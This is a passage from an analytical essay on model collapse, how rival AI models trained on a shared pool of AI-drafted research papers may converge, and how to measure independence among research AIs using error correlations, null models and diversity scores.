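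So descriptions in pretraining text can change what a model chooses to do as well as what it says is true. But these documents described AI systems, and a model may respond more strongly to text about how something like itself behaves than to text about batteries. The same method would work for research priorities. A team could pretrain two models of this size, giving one the AI-drafted versions of several thousand papers and the other the human versions, and then ask both to divide a research budget.

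## Several developers training on one shared literature

A model that picks up a framing from AI-drafted papers will tend to repeat it in the papers it drafts, and developers will train later models on those papers. According to the fourth premise, rival models pick up the same framings this way. Whether repeated rounds of training make rival models more alike depends mostly on how much human-written text each developer keeps in its training data.

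### One model trained on its own output

In the simplest case, a single developer's model writes all the text that trains its successor. Suppose 100 papers on a battery material each name one main obstacle, and only one paper names manufacturing. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new papers, picking each obstacle at random in those proportions. The chance that none of the new papers names manufacturing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, manufacturing is missing from the next model's training data, and that model cannot bring it back.

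*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process in a simplified language model that chooses among fixed options. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, a single option eventually takes over. The chance that a given option survives equals its original share, so a framing found in 60% of the papers has a 60% chance of ending up as the only one. With *n* papers per generation, the chance that two papers by the same model name different obstacles is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*n* each generation. That chance takes about 69 generations to halve with 100 papers per generation, but only about seven with 10.

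Real models can lose variety faster, because random sampling is only one source of error. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) also list errors from the limits of the network and its training. They add that common settings make a model favour its most probable words, which removes rare expressions and ideas from its output.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, measured how much GPT-2, a small model from 2019, declines when trained on its own output. In each round, Wang fine-tuned a fresh copy on 2,000 passages and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. When the previous round's model wrote all the passages, perplexity rose from 33.5 to 126.9 in seven rounds. When it wrote half of them and people wrote the rest, perplexity rose only to 35.9.

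### The dispute over model collapse

Many of the best-known warnings about model collapse come from studies in which researchers threw away all earlier data after each round of training. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that developers keep their existing data and add new text to it. Developers have also been collecting more data and filtering it better.

Keeping the old data greatly reduces the buildup of error in simple statistical models. If the first model's error is 1 and every generation replaces the data, each round adds another 1, and the tenth model's error is 10. If every generation instead keeps the old data and adds an equal batch of new text, the larger corpus dilutes each new error. The second round adds 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on, so the total is about 1.55 by the tenth model and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Vu and colleagues cite later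 work that extends this result well beyond the simplest case. The limit holds even if the human-written share of the corpus shrinks towards zero, although some of the proofs require that the output of machine text not grow too fast.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while another team disagreed because the error had stopped rising. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which is true if any deterioration counts. But the deterioration can be slight, as when GPT-2's perplexity rose from 33.5 to 34.4 with a quarter of its training passages machine-written.

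Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that leading models are unlikely to suffer catastrophic or ever-growing errors. They do expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how quickly. For research AIs, this expected loss matters more than the rest of the dispute. A framing that appears in one paper in a hundred has little effect on average error, so a model could improve on every standard test and still stop suggesting work on manufacturing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of rare patterns as the erasure of under-represented content. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also argues against relying on averages. A developer trains one line of models, so it can't average errors across thousands of lines. In that paper's experiment, the variety within a single line was certain to vanish eventually.

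Researchers also disagree about how quickly models would collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before total collapse became noticeable, even if developers replaced all their data every time. But this treats all text as one large sample. Seddik and colleagues point out that a model has far fewer examples of what follows any particular context, so variety can disappear there much sooner. For example, a narrow research topic may have only a few dozen papers.

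A more abstract result suggests that having several developers could make the problem harder to manage. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a generator that must learn to produce new, valid sentences of an unknown language while an adversary mixes the generator's own past outputs, including its mistakes, into the examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language, the replayed outputs do no harm. Under weaker guarantees, the generator can handle some sets of languages only when its outputs are not replayed. One way to cope is to ignore any example that matches an earlier output. A developer could in principle record everything its own model writes, but it has no such record for its rivals' models.

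### Learning from rivals' private data

Vu and colleagues analysed a setting in which each developer has public human-written data, which its rivals also have, and private human-written data, which they don't. After every round, each model adds the same amount of newly generated text to a pool that every developer uses. α is the share of generated text in the training data, and β is the private share of the human-written remainder.

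| Data | Weight in training | Share if α and β are both 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by all the models | α | 50% |
| Private, human-written | (1 − α)β | 25% |
| Public, human-written | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 25% |

With three developers, rivals' models produce two-thirds of the generated text that each developer trains on, so at these settings they supply a third of its training data.

In their mathematical analysis, Vu and colleagues replaced language models with linear regressions, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. Each model's average estimate is a weighted sum of what can be learned from the public data and from each private dataset. A developer's model initially gives no weight to rivals' private data, but it gives that data some weight after the first exchange because rivals' outputs reflect it. The models become homogeneous to the extent that these weights become the same.

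This exchange can be useful. For example, one developer might have private records of conductivity experiments and another might have records of failed attempts at manufacturing. Each developer's model is weak on the other's subject at first, but can learn something about it from the other's papers. Vu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, models whose estimates are biased by gaps in their own data can all lose that bias. In their calculations for four developers, small to moderate amounts of generated text made the estimates more accurate than none, especially when private data had a large weight. If developers used only generated text after the first round, the errors grew with each generation.

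They also ran an experiment with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Facebook. Each copy specialised in a different private dataset: SciQ (physics, chemistry and biology questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or ARC (school science questions). The public data was a collection of books. They trained the models for 15 generations, with 12,500 examples per model in each, and set α and β to 0, 0.5 or 1. After every generation, they measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the answers, on all three sets of questions.

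Without generated text, the models did worse on each other's subjects than on their own. In one comparison, the specialist had a loss of about 2 on its task, while a model specializing in another subject had a loss of about 3. The second model's loss fell to about 2 once the models exchanged text. At α = 0.5, the three models came to perform similarly on each task, whatever the value of β.

The models did converge, but largely because the weaker ones improved. Two models with the same loss can still make different mistakes, and the experiment did not have them choose research questions. It also made the exchange unusually easy, because the models generated text from prompts in the private question sets, which filled the pool with material from each specialty. A published paper reveals much less about the private data behind the model that drafted it. The experiment's share of generated text,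 one half, was also far larger than the earlier illustrative estimates for AI-drafted papers, which were 0.4% of a whole corpus and 15% of the research papers on a new topic.

### A worked example with two developers

A small calculation makes it easier to see how much likeness the pool can add. Let a developer's position be the number of conductivity projects among every ten battery projects that its research AI proposes. Its anchor is the position the AI would have if it trained only on the human-written text the developer keeps. Each new model's position is

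position = (1 − α) × anchor + α × pool average,

where the pool average is the average position in the papers drafted by all the developers' previous models.

Suppose two developers have anchors of 0 and 10 and write equal amounts, and α is 0.2. The pool average is 5, so the first developer moves to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the second to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The average of 1 and 9 is still 5, so the developers stay at 1 and 9 in every later generation. The gap between them narrows from 10 to 8 in the first generation and remains 8 after that.

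If each developer keeps no old data and starts each new model from its last one, the previous position replaces the anchor in the formula. The first generation again reaches 1 and 9, but the second reaches 1.8 and 8.2 and the third 2.44 and 7.56, so the gap shrinks by a fifth each generation.

| Generation | Gap with anchors | Gap without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.4 |
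| 5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.1 |

Real developers are probably closer to the anchored case. Vu and colleagues found that the makers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models reused earlier training data, at least while they still published their sources. They also say that developers generally start an updated model from the old one's weights, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model trained that way. This disagreement matters less to the calculation than it may seem, because a developer who starts from old weights but retrains on the old data still has an anchor.

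Anchors can drift, however. *The One-Word Census* (2026) notes that people who write with AI help adopt the models' most common answer and publish it, so that answer can return to training data even if no model trains directly on another's output. A chemist who has read twenty introductions about conductivity may well write the next one the same way, with or without a chatbot. If developers keep adding such papers to their human-written data, their anchors will move towards each other, and the outcome will fall between the two columns of the table.

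Anchors of 0 and 10 also exaggerate how much rivals differ initially. Since developers' sources overlap heavily, 4 and 6 may be more realistic. With α at 0.2, those developers settle at 4.2 and 5.8, so the pool narrows an already small gap only from 2 to 1.6. They are similar mostly because of the human literature they share. The pool makes them more similar, as the fourth premise requires, but only modestly unless α is large or the anchors drift.

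The formula also assumes that a model's position shifts in proportion to the share of generated text. The experiments with planted facts and metaphors give reason to doubt this, because models readily adopted a familiar metaphor but resisted a strange one.

In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive the same rule for any number of models, with an extra term for models that don't fit their training data exactly. Their version also allows a developer to take more text from some models than from others. If each of the two developers with anchors of 0 and 10 gets nine-tenths of its generated text from its own earlier model and a tenth from its rival's, the gap settles at about 9.5 instead of 8. A company that trains heavily on its own model's output could therefore use a lot of synthetic text without its model becoming much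 more like its competitors'.

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues used four image generators and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. One generator had pictures from all ten classes, while the others had pictures from only a few classes, such as cats and deer. In each round, they fine-tuned the generators on a mixture of real pictures and one another's output. More generated pictures, and more links between the generators, usually made the outputs more alike, but generators that trained only on their own output remained different. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability, so a persistent difference between models may just mean that they are making different errors.

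### Who writes most of the pool

With more developers, the result depends on who publishes most. Suppose there are four, one with an anchor of 10 and three with anchors of 0, and α is still 0.2. If all four developers' models write equal shares of the pool, the pool average is 2.5 and the three move to 0.5. If the first developer's model writes 70% of the pool, the average is 7 and the other three move to 1.4.

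The first developer settles at 8.5 when every developer's model writes an equal share of the papers and at 9.4 when its own model writes 70% of them. The gap between it and the others is 8 in both cases. Publishing more pulls the others towards its position but doesn't make the group more alike. How alike they become depends on α and on whether they keep their anchors.

Without anchors, a dominant publisher has much more influence. All four developers would converge on the pool average, which stays at 2.5 if they write equal shares of the papers and at 7 if the first writes 70%. After ten generations, the three that began at 0 would be at about 2.2 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. By writing most of the papers, a company could set the priorities of its competitors' research AIs without persuading anyone that those priorities were right.

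Vu and colleagues observe that if one provider dominated completely, the many-model case would reduce to the single-model case. They cite a market estimate from January 2025 that gave ChatGPT 340 million monthly users, Google's Gemini 80 million and Claude 2 million. Those figures are long out of date, and most people who use a chatbot don't write papers with it. The useful figure would be each developer's share of the AI-drafted papers in a given field. The surveys described earlier estimate how much text is machine-written, but generally not whose model wrote it.

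### Whether more developers slow the decline

The pool can also protect the models that learn from it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group and fine-tuned each model on its own part. They then pooled and shuffled everything the models wrote, divided it again, and repeated this for ten rounds.

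A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text. Over the full ten rounds, groups of four did best, and the best number rose to 16 with larger models. Hodel and West suggest that text that teaches nothing new to the model that wrote it may still teach something to a model with different training. They add that each model in a large group trains on less text, which is an advantage once the text has become bad. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round made the groups' results more similar, but larger groups still did better over longer periods.

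Wang found a much smaller benefit from using several models. With only machine-written text and a pool of fixed size, perplexity after seven rounds was 87.6 points above the comparison model's when one model wrote the pool and 85.6 points above when five did. With half human text, the figures were 2.20 and 2.18. Wang fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 in each generation, while Hodel and West kept training the same copies, which may explain part of the disagreement. But when developers keep plenty of human text, performance declines little anyway, so using several models can't help much.

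Both experiments measured how well the models predicted real text, not whether they grew more alike. Models could maintain their performance by learning from one another while their ideas converged. The benefit also requires competing models that differ, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that current models often give very similar answers.

Mutual training can also speed up the loss of variety. Gao and Li (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, analysed a text model and an image model that learn from each other's output. As the text became more uniform, so did the images, which made the text more uniform still. Images for rare texts collapsed faster than those for common texts, which stayed more varied. Regularly adding outside data prevented the collapse, much as the anchors do in the worked example.

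### Contamination as an epidemic

Wang pairs GPT-2 experiments with a mathematical model that treats machine-written text like an infection. It has two populations, text corpora and AI models, whose members are each clean, contaminated, or cleaned. Contaminated AI models add machine-written text to corpora, and contaminated corpora contaminate the AI models that developers train on them. Corpora recover when someone filters out the machine-written text, and AI models recover when developers retrain them on clean data. In the version Wang prefers, both can become contaminated again.

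As in epidemiology, the outcome depends on a reproduction number, R₀. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. The formula is

R₀ = √[(*c* × *m*) / (*d* × *r*)].

Here *c* is the monthly rate at which models contaminate corpora, *m* is the rate at which corpora contaminate models, *d* is the rate at which contaminated corpora are cleaned or go out of use, and *r* is the rate at which developers retrain or retire contaminated models. Wang's central scenario gives √[(0.216 × 0.340) / (0.119 × 0.090)], or about 2.62. An optimistic scenario gives 1.10 and a pessimistic one 6.63.

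As Wang says, these numbers describe scenarios, not real-world measurements. The cleaning rate, for instance, is a detection accuracy of about 85% multiplied by a rough figure of 12% for the share of platforms that use detectors. The model counts a corpus as contaminated once its machine-written share passes a threshold, so it treats a corpus just over the threshold the same as one that is nearly all machine text. Contamination above the threshold should measurably harm quality, but AI-drafted papers could shift the priorities of an AI system trained on them without any measurable harm to quality.

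The equations also assume that all corpora and models mix evenly. Wang tested this by simulating a network of 100 corpora and 50 models. When the network was dense and even, the equations matched the simulation closely, with an R² of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When a fifth of the models had ten times the traffic of the others, R² fell to 0.29. The network would be similarly uneven if a few very large developers wrote much of the shared literature.

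The model's main limitation for judging how alike the AIs become is that it includes whether a corpus is contaminated but not what the contamination contains. Two research AIs that had adopted opposite priorities from different rivals would both count as contaminated, even though they might disagree more than before.

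## What it means for two research AIs to be independent

Whether two research AIs are independent depends on why their answers match or differ. Fully independent AIs can agree most of the time, while AIs that disagree are not necessarily independent.

Two systems are independent on a question if, once you know the truth and the question's difficulty, learning one system's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. Suppose developer A's AI and developer B's AI are each asked whether an additive makes a solid electrolyte crack, and it does. They are independent if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, and if the same holds for additives that don't cause cracking. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defines independence for human experts in almost the same way, but without the condition about difficulty.

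The words "given the truth" are necessary because reliable systems tend to agree. If two independent AIs are each right on five-sixths of yes-or-no questions, then on average they will both be right on 25 questions out of 36 and both wrong on one. A's answer therefore helps you guess B's, but only because both are usually right.

Two sources can give different answers without being independent. A student who always contradicted his neighbour, for example, would depend on her completely. Barnett imagines a less extreme case, in which a student, Chad, rolls a die for each question in a logic exam. He copies his neighbour Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Chad and Beth differ on about a sixth of the questions, yet anyone who knows Beth's answer learns nothing more from Chad's. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so some of the variety in their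 answers may add no information either.

Dependence doesn't require copying either. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a rule that is right 90% of the time and nobody misapplies. They may all have discovered the rule separately. If they all say the chicken is male, the chance that they are right is still only 90%, because anyone using the rule would have said the same. Likewise, if rival AIs had all learned one rule of thumb from the battery literature and applied it without error, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one AI's answer.

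### When another expert adds nothing

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

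Goldman's proof uses likelihood ratios, which compare how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the additive causes cracking, and let *A* and *B* stand for the two AIs' each saying that it does. The ratio for both answers together is

[P(*A* | *H*) / P(*A* | not *H*)] × [P(*B* | *A* and *H*) / P(*B* | *A* and not *H*)].

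B contributes the second bracket. Suppose A answers yes 80% of the time when *H* is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The first bracket is then 4. The table shows the effect of B's agreement if *H* had a 50% probability at the start.

| How B reaches its answer | Chance that B joins A's yes if *H* is true | Chance if *H* is false | Combined ratio | Confidence in *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
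| Always repeats A | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Repeats A's yes 40% of the time, at random | 40% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Catches some of A's mistakes | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Independently, with A's accuracy | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

Goldman calls B a "non-discriminating reflector" of A if B is as likely to go along with A when A is wrong as when A is right. Two experts can also both reflect a third. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson could presume that experts are independent unless there was evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field have very often learned from the same experts. His objection applies at least as strongly to AIs trained on the same papers.

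Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and gives a qualified defence of judging by how many people hold each view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about weather but be good judges of forecasters, so if many sensible people who know the forecaster's record trust the forecast, that is some reason to trust it too. Jennifer Lackey argued similarly in 2013 that a person can rely on a source while still assessing its reliability and watching for signs of error, and that such a person's agreement counts for something.

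Barnett accepts much of this but explains it by whether you could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Beth answers five-sixths of exam questions correctly, and Chad copies her answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. Chad's agreement then raises the chance that Beth's answer is right from 83% to 91%, because he might have disagreed. If you already know that Chad has checked Beth's general record and decided to copy her, his copying gives you no further evidence that she is right.

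A developer could vet papers in the way Coady and Lackey have in mind, by testing the claims in its training papers and discarding the ones that failed. Its AI's agreement with a paper would then be evidence for the paper. But the filters that developers have described mainly remove duplicates, damaged text and unwanted languages, so passing them is little evidence that a claim is true.

Examining the same evidence as another expert is also different from adopting that expert's opinion. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when they judge the evidence for themselves. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and still use the same test results. Two research AIs that analyse the same conductivity measurements could likewise catch each other's mistakes,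 which they could not do if both just repeated a paper's conclusion.

Two research AIs that rely on the same evidence can still make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several models classifying the same case. If three models each have a 10% chance of being wrong and learned from separate random datasets, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they learned from one dataset, and their errors arise because it sometimes contains no similar cases, that chance is 10%. Training more models on the same data helps only where the errors come from randomness in the training itself.

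### The effective number of sources

Complete dependence and complete independence are both rare, so a measure of what lies between them is useful. Suppose *n* AIs estimate an electrolyte's conductivity and you take the average. Each AI's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two AIs have correlation *r*. The variance of the average's error is then

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* independent systems it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

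*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Three systems count as three independent ones if the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, and as one if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.78, they count as 3/2.56, or about 1.2. Adding more systems with the same correlation would barely help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.3.

The formula assumes that all the systems are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that you combine the answers by simple averaging. It also leaves out any constant error they share. If three AIs all overestimate conductivity by the same amount and their other errors are independent, *r* is 0 and they count as three independent systems, but averaging their answers won't remove the overestimate.

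### Testing the forecasting result

The figure of 0.78 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability that the event would happen. The outcomes were all known by then, so Spiro also ran the analysis without 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

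Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 70% for an event that happened has an error of −0.3. The models' errors correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82 in the three pairs, averaging 0.77, or 0.78 without the suspect questions. Spiro concludes that the models are effectively one oracle with some noise and puts their effective number at 1.3, although the formula gives 1.2.

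This way of measuring errors makes even ideal forecasters look alike, because the same outcome enters both errors. For example, two forecasters might predict events that happen half the time. Each always says either 75% or 25%, and the events happen at those rates. Given the outcome, their forecasts are independent.

When an event happens, a forecaster has said 75% three times out of four, for an error of −0.25, and 25% the rest of the time, for an error of −0.75. The average error is −0.375. When an event doesn't happen, the average is +0.375. Both forecasters therefore tend to have negative errors on the same events and positive errors on the others. The covariance of their errors is 0.375², or about 0.141, and each forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.1875, so the correlation is 0.141/0.1875 = 0.75.

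These imaginary forecasters are about as accurate as the real models. Their average squared error, called the Brier score, is 0.1875, while the models' scores on all 568 questions ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. Independent forecasters of this quality could therefore produce a correlation of roughly 0.75, so most of the correlation that Spiro found may have nothing to do with shared training.

The example also shows that the effective number can badly understate the value of agreement. Three such forecasters would count as only 1.2 sources. Yet if all three said 75%, the odds in favour of the event would be 3 × 3 × 3 to 1, or about 96%. Averaging their forecasts gives only 75% and discards most of their information.

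This doesn't show that the real models were independent. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared bias is better evidence of a common problem than the correlation is. Much of their error was also avoidable, since the Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084. A fairer test using the same data would measure how far each model's forecast was from the community's forecast instead of from the outcome. If the models differed from the community in the same direction on the same questions, the shared outcome could not explain it.

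### When two models are both wrong

Another way to exclude agreement that arises because both models are right is to look only at questions they both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, run at Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. The real pairs did so 60% of the time on average. For 349 models on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance.

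Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture added almost 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more often. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5 points more agreement on Helm. A few pairs were nearly identical for no known reason, including a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time.

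Shared errors can make one model a poor judge of another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers in place of the answer key, this overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which exam writers try to avoid. If three-quarters of all mistakes on a question go to one plausible option and the rest are split evenly between the other two, independent models will agree on 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of their joint errors, which is almost the Helm average. Tempting options might also explain part of the effect of accuracy, since the questions that strong models still get wrong may be the ones with the most tempting wrong options. If the answer key is wrong, two models that know the right answer will appear to share an error.

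### What to compare agreement with

A null model specifies how much agreement to expect between systems if they were independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that agreement can be called excessive only in comparison with a null model, and analysts can reasonably choose different null models.

A simple null model predicts how often two AIs agree from their accuracy alone. If two independent AIs are each right 80% of the time, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both AIs always get them right, while each AI independently has a 60% chance of getting a hard question right. Their overall accuracy is still 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the hard ones. That makes 76% overall, which is 8 points higher than the null model predicts,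 entirely because the questions vary in difficulty.

Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the null model using item response theory, a method from educational testing. For question *i* and model *j*,

P(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They fitted this to data from the same two leaderboards, treating each answer option as a separate item so that tempting wrong options were included. They then checked whether the models' remaining errors still correlated. Compared with null models that left out difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

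The models may still not be independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a study has learned the same mistake, they all fail the question, and the method rates the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues fitted only OpenAI's models from Helm, the correlations among them almost vanished, then reappeared as the team added models from other companies. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, trained to predict whether people earn over $50,000. They appeared unrelated until the team added other kinds of program to the analysis.

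Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. They therefore advise researchers to decide beforehand, on theoretical grounds, what a null model may account for, to include varied systems, and to report results under several null models. For Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or just too similar for the method to work. On Hugging Face, a richer model of ability split the systems into two clusters that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

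The right null model for research AIs depends on the purpose of the test. To measure how much machine-written papers add to the similarity between AIs' answers, one could estimate each question's difficulty from the success rate of human experts who answered without AI. Mistakes that AIs and people both learned from the older literature would then count as difficulty, leaving only the additional similarity. But someone deciding how far to trust three agreeing AIs should count those inherited mistakes against the agreement, because they make it less reliable whatever their source. The same data could therefore show little added dependence from machine-written papers and still give good reason to discount the agreement.

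### Three hard cases

Suppose two AIs correctly say that an electrolyte decomposes in moist air, and both learned this from the same paper. Their answers are not independent, since both would have been wrong if the paper had been. A study of errors can't detect this dependence, because neither AI made an error. The answer may still be very trustworthy if twenty laboratories have confirmed the paper's result, but that confidence comes from the laboratories, and the second AI's agreement adds nothing to it.

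If the paper is wrong and both AIs repeat its false claim, the shared mistake suggests a shared source but doesn't prove one. Two AIs that separately analyzed data from a faulty instrument could make the same mistake, even if both were careful. The more arbitrary the mistake, the less likely they are to make it independently. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is such an odd phrase that models which repeat it almost certainly got it from related texts. A plausible but false explanation for battery failure is much weaker evidence of a shared source.

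Two AIs might also choose the same research question because it is the most important one. Alves and Posselt, following Lackey, note that people can hold identical views for entirely different reasons, so agreement doesn't imply dependence. If both AIs propose work on conductivity, a researcher could check for dependence by telling them that a new material has solved that problem but manufacturing remains difficult. An AI that chose conductivity for its importance should now choose something else, whereas one that was repeating what is common in the literature may not. The test can't detect dependence between two AIs that inherited the same way of weighing reasons. Even a well-founded choice also leaves other questions unstudied if every AI makes it.

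### A separate test for priorities

The studies of shared errors described above all need a right answer or a known outcome. Research priorities often have neither, which leaves no shared errors to examine. For example, battery researchers can disagree about whether conductivity or manufacturing deserves the next grant, and they may still disagree ten years later, partly because nobody will know what the unfunded project would have found.

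One can instead measure how widely the choices spread. Give several rival AIs the same background information and the same list of ten battery projects, switch off web search, and have each choose one project many times, with the list in a new order each time. For two AIs, let *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ be the shares of choices that go to project *i*. The chance that a choice by one matches a choice by the other is

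match rate = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*₁₀*q*₁₀.

The average over all pairs of AIs measures how concentrated the group is. Each pair must contain two different AIs, because an AI that always picks the same project still adds variety if its rivals pick others.

Suppose each AI chooses the conductivity project 60% of the time and divides its other choices evenly among the other nine projects. The match rate, or the chance that two AIs choose the same project, is 0.6² + 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.38, compared with 0.10 for random choice. If human researchers, asked separately, chose conductivity 30% of the time and divided their other choices evenly, their match rate would be about 0.14.

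The random baseline is easy to calculate, but agreement that comes from a sensible preference for important projects is counted as excess. The human baseline adjusts for importance as far as people recognise it, but it also treats their fashions and blind spots as normal. It also depends on who takes part, since forty electrochemists would probably choose differently from a group that included manufacturing engineers. Researchers should therefore name their baseline before collecting the AIs' choices, and ideally report results against both. The human participants would need to answer without AI help, because otherwise their choices might already reflect the influence being studied.

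If the AIs choose from a fixed list of projects, the calculation is simple, but whoever wrote the list decides how the projects are framed. Letting the AIs propose their own projects would test framing too, but someone would have to decide when two proposals count as the same. Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what a suitable null model for free-form text would be. For now, the best substitute is probably a comparison with proposals that people wrote from the same background information.

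## Whether rival research AIs already think alike, and why

Rival models give similar answers when researchers ask them for hypotheses, project ideas or even the name of a tree. It is less certain how much more similar these answers are than people's would be, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the similarity comes from training on AI-written papers.

### Hypotheses from twelve models

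Bisht and colleagues ran the most direct test, which they call the hypothesis hivemind. They gave three models each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model read each paper in full and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it, repeating this ten times. In a separate task, the models saw only a summary of the experiments and had to identify the hypothesis being tested. Because that task has a right answer, it shows how similar the outputs become when the models should agree.

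The team compared the hypotheses using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the average similarity between outputs about the same paper.

| Source of the two outputs | New hypothesis, materials | New hypothesis, biology | Recovered hypothesis, materials | Recovered hypothesis, biology |
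|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Models from two companies | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Asking a competitor's model for a new hypothesis therefore gives one only slightly less similar to the first than asking the same model again. Most of the difference comes from switching models rather than switching companies. On the materials papers, switching to another model from the same company lowers the similarity by 0.06, and switching companies as well lowers it by a further 0.02.

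Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contains, using a measure called the Vendi score. They put the similarities between the ten texts in a 10 × 10 table, divided each entry by 10, and calculated the table's eigenvalues λ, ten numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set's content is spread over independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The score ranges from 1, when all ten texts are identical (one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0), to 10, when they have nothing in common (each eigenvalue is 0.1). Ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9 on the materials papers, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. On the biology papers, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. By comparison, ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials and 7.4 in biology.

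The Vendi score is largely the average similarity in another form, so it adds little to the similarity figures. If every pair in a set of ten has the same similarity *s*, one eigenvalue is (1 + 9*s*)/10 and the other nine are (1 − *s*)/10. Setting *s* to 0.72 gives a score of about 3.1, close to the measured 2.9. Any problem with the similarities therefore also affects the score.

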